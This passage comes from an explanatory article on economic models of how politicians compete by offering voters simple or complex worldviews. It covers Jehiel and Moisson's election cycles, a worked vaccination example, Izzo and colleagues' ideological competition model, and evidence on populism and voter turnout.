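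People who can handle two categories vote for the one-category worldview only because nobody offers them a better one they can follow. A challenger who offered a two-category worldview would still lose, with 25% of the electorate's support against 45%, and the remaining 30% abstaining.

The length of the cycle depends on how many people can handle each level of complexity. If 20% could handle up to three categories and 25% up to four, adding a fourth category would narrowly beat returning to one, with 56% of the votes cast. The cycle would then take four elections instead of three.

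### Cheap policies and costly distinctions

A politician with a one-category worldview always chooses the policy with the lowest immediate cost, even when it does serious damage later. Such a politician expects every policy to have the same chance of success in every situation, and so sees no reason to pay more for one than another.

An example based on one by Jehiel and Moisson shows that more categories don't always lead to better policy. Suppose mild and severe outbreaks are equally common, and controlling one is worth 100 points. If the government does nothing, a mild outbreak comes under control 60% of the time and a severe one 20%. Vaccination always works, but it subtracts 50 points in a mild outbreak and 70 in a severe one. The best policy is to vaccinate only in severe outbreaks. The table shows what governments do at each stage of a three-election cycle, with the average net benefit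 in brackets.

| Categories | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing (60) | Do nothing (20) | 40 |
| 2 | Vaccinate (50) | Do nothing (20) | 35 |
| 3 | Do nothing (60) | Vaccinate (30) | 45 |

The two-category worldview separates vaccination from doing nothing but leaves out how severe the outbreak is. A government that holds this view expects doing nothing to work 40% of the time, which is too low for mild outbreaks and too high for severe ones. It therefore makes the wrong choice in both situations and does worse than a government that never vaccinates. Jehiel and Moisson also show that having more voters who can handle complex worldviews can make policy better or worse over the whole cycle.

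Adding categories may not help if they separate situations instead of policies. A small country's climate, for example, depends mostly on what the rest of the world does. The categories that best fit its climate record may therefore separate good years from bad ones but group all the country's own climate policies together, so its government will still choose the cheapest.

Having many similar options can also lead to spending cuts. If a worldview puts a $100 million programme and a $95 million programme in the same category, the government will choose the cheaper one. Later governments then judge the whole category by that programme's results, which makes even cheaper programmes look similar to it. As the steps between policies become very small, every policy in the cycle moves towards the cheapest.

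### Parties with different goals

Politicians in both models want what voters want. *Ideological Competition* (Izzo, Martin and Callander, 2023) instead studies two parties with different policy goals. Each party offers a model of how moving policy to the right affects people's welfare. Voters adopt whichever model better fits their experience, and that model influences how they vote.

Each party wants voters to believe its policy works extremely well, but a model that exaggerates the policy's effect too much won't fit the record. In equilibrium, the parties offer models on either side of the one they expect to fit best, and neither ever offers the true model.

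The parties can exaggerate more when past policies were moderate. Suppose one model predicts that welfare rises by 1 point for each step to the right, and another predicts 5 points. After a move of a tenth of a step, they predict gains of 0.1 and 0.5 points, and random variation could easily obscure the difference. After a move of two steps, they predict gains of 2 and 10 points, and voters can more easily tell which prediction is closer to the actual result.

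Competition doesn't always favour simple accounts. In an extended version of the model, parties shift the blame for failures by adding causes unrelated to policy, such as features of the population. Izzo and colleagues give the example of the American South after the Civil War. Formerly enslaved people gained political rights there while corruption was rising for unrelated reasons, and white politicians persuaded many voters that Black political power was the cause.

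José Luis Montiel Olea and Andrea Prat extended this approach in a 2025 working paper. According to Jehiel and Moisson, voters in the paper's model use both politicians' worldviews to form their own, and a politician's choice of worldview has three components. The first is fit, or how well the worldview explains the record. The second is simplicity, because a complicated worldview may overfit the record. The third is fear, or suggesting that the opponent's worldview leads to bad results. Simplicity can therefore help a politician even with voters who could follow a more complicated worldview.

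Other research finds that simple accounts can be appealing for reasons besides limited capacity. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea et al., 2019) compares people who see the same data but use different numbers of variables to make predictions. The results suggest that people with simpler models are the most confident when data are scarce, while those with more complex models are usually the most confident when data are plentiful. Simple accounts of a new policy may therefore have confident supporters while there is little evidence about it.

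Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that even someone who follows Bayes' rule can come to favour the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. In one example, a worker whose career is going badly might have no ability, or might have some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. The second explanation requires more coincidences, so the worker comes to believe the first. Jin also shows that a more complex explanation can be favoured if it still fits almost as well when its details are slightly wrong.

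### Testing the assumptions

Voters often disagree about goals, not just about what works. Baskaran, Hessami and Sohl (2025) found in *Populist Policymakers* that candidates of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, succeeded in local politics because voters strongly preferred the party's brand. Its positions on refugees and gender issues were particularly important to voters. Some of these voters may have been mistaken about the effects of immigration, but the results are also consistent with their having different values from other voters.

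Beliefs and values can also affect each other. In *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities*, Ash, Mukand and Rodrik model politicians who try to change both how voters think the world works and which group they identify with. In their model, each kind of appeal can strengthen the other. For instance, a politician who persuades voters that trade destroys jobs might more easily persuade them that they belong to a neglected working class.

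Jehiel and Moisson's assumption that incumbents can't change their worldviews is too strict, but their main results still hold if incumbents update their predictions and keep the same categories. Real politicians do update, as Brzezinski and Garicano (2026) found in *Narrative Entanglement*, which analysed speeches in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. After Russia invaded Ukraine, politicians changed what they said about both the economic and the environmental effects of climate policy. These changes would be a problem for the model only if politicians had also started to group policies differently.

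The cycle depends more on how voters treat politicians they can't follow. If these voters supported the incumbent instead of abstaining, an incumbent with two categories would beat a challenger with three by 55% to 45%, and a challenger with one by 70% to 30%. The cycle would stop at two categories, the most the median voter can handle.

The least realistic assumption is that voters weigh the whole record. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor argues in *The Cognitive Complexity of Ideologies and the Ambitious Aspirations of Ideologists* (2025) that most people think about politics in terms of friends and foes. Voters who think this way might follow a party label without checking anyone's predictions against the evidence.

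Competition between parties can produce cycles even when voters don't weigh all the evidence. Eliaz and Rubinstein show this in *Election Campaign with Statements*, where voters look at past cases one at a time until they find one that confirms or refutes something a party has said.

Cycles may depend more on politicians supplying the worldviews. When Jehiel and Moisson let voters form their own worldview, the best one they can handle, the cycle sometimes disappears. When it remains, it has a different cause, which is that the majority may prefer policy A to B, B to C and C to A.

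### Populism and turnout

The models explain how politicians who offer simple accounts of policy could keep returning to power even if voters aren't selfish and don't forget the past. They don't show that this is why populists win real elections, and the historical examples only illustrate how the models might apply.

Some evidence suggests that populists use simpler language. Levy and colleagues cite an analysis of 78,855 utterances in the Italian parliament, which found that members began to speak in more complex language after moving from a populist group to a mainstream one. But people can also express a complex worldview in simple language. For example, the view that vaccination is worthwhile only in severe outbreaks is easy to put in plain words, though it distinguishes both between policies and between situations.

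Jehiel and Moisson give sharp increases in tariffs and rent controls as examples of short-sighted policies that follow from simple worldviews. These examples don't fit a one-category worldview well, because it implies that policy makes no difference to later results, while people who support tariffs or rent caps usually expect them to achieve a lot. Those supporters are more like Levy and colleagues' simple group, which expects too much from a few policies. Jehiel and Moisson's model fits inaction better, such as someone refusing to pay for climate policy because they think it would achieve nothing.

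Jehiel and Moisson also predict that turnout will fall as worldviews become more complex and rise sharply when a challenger returns to the simplest one. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which had the highest turnout of any national vote in the United Kingdom since 1992. But voters may have turned out because the stakes were high or the result looked close, and a referendum isn't a contest between an incumbent and a challenger.

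Broader studies give the prediction some support. *Awakening the sleeping giant* (Kostelka and Krejcova, 2025) links the surge in turnout at European Parliament elections since 2014 to the rise of Eurosceptic parties. Leininger and Meijers studied 31 European countries from 1970 to 2018 and report in a London School of Economics post (LSE, 2020) that turnout in Central and Eastern Europe was higher when at least one populist party was already in parliament. However, in a survey of Italians during the 2024 European elections, Castaldo, Di Mauro and Memoli (2025) found that some forms of populism went with lower turnout.

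Populists can also motivate their opponents to vote, so higher turnout wouldn't prove that voters had found a worldview they could follow. A more specific prediction is that turnout will stay high at the next election, when the populist is the incumbent. In the example with four groups of voters, everyone votes whenever a one-category worldview is on offer, whoever offers it. Turnout falls to 70% only when the choice is between a two-category worldview and a three-category one.

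Researchers could also compare the two models by following the same voters over several elections. If Levy and colleagues are right, people who believe that only policing reduces crime should become more confident in policing while crime falls under a government that also funds social programmes. If Jehiel and Moisson are right, people should switch to a simple account when they can no longer follow the alternatives, whether or not crime has fallen.
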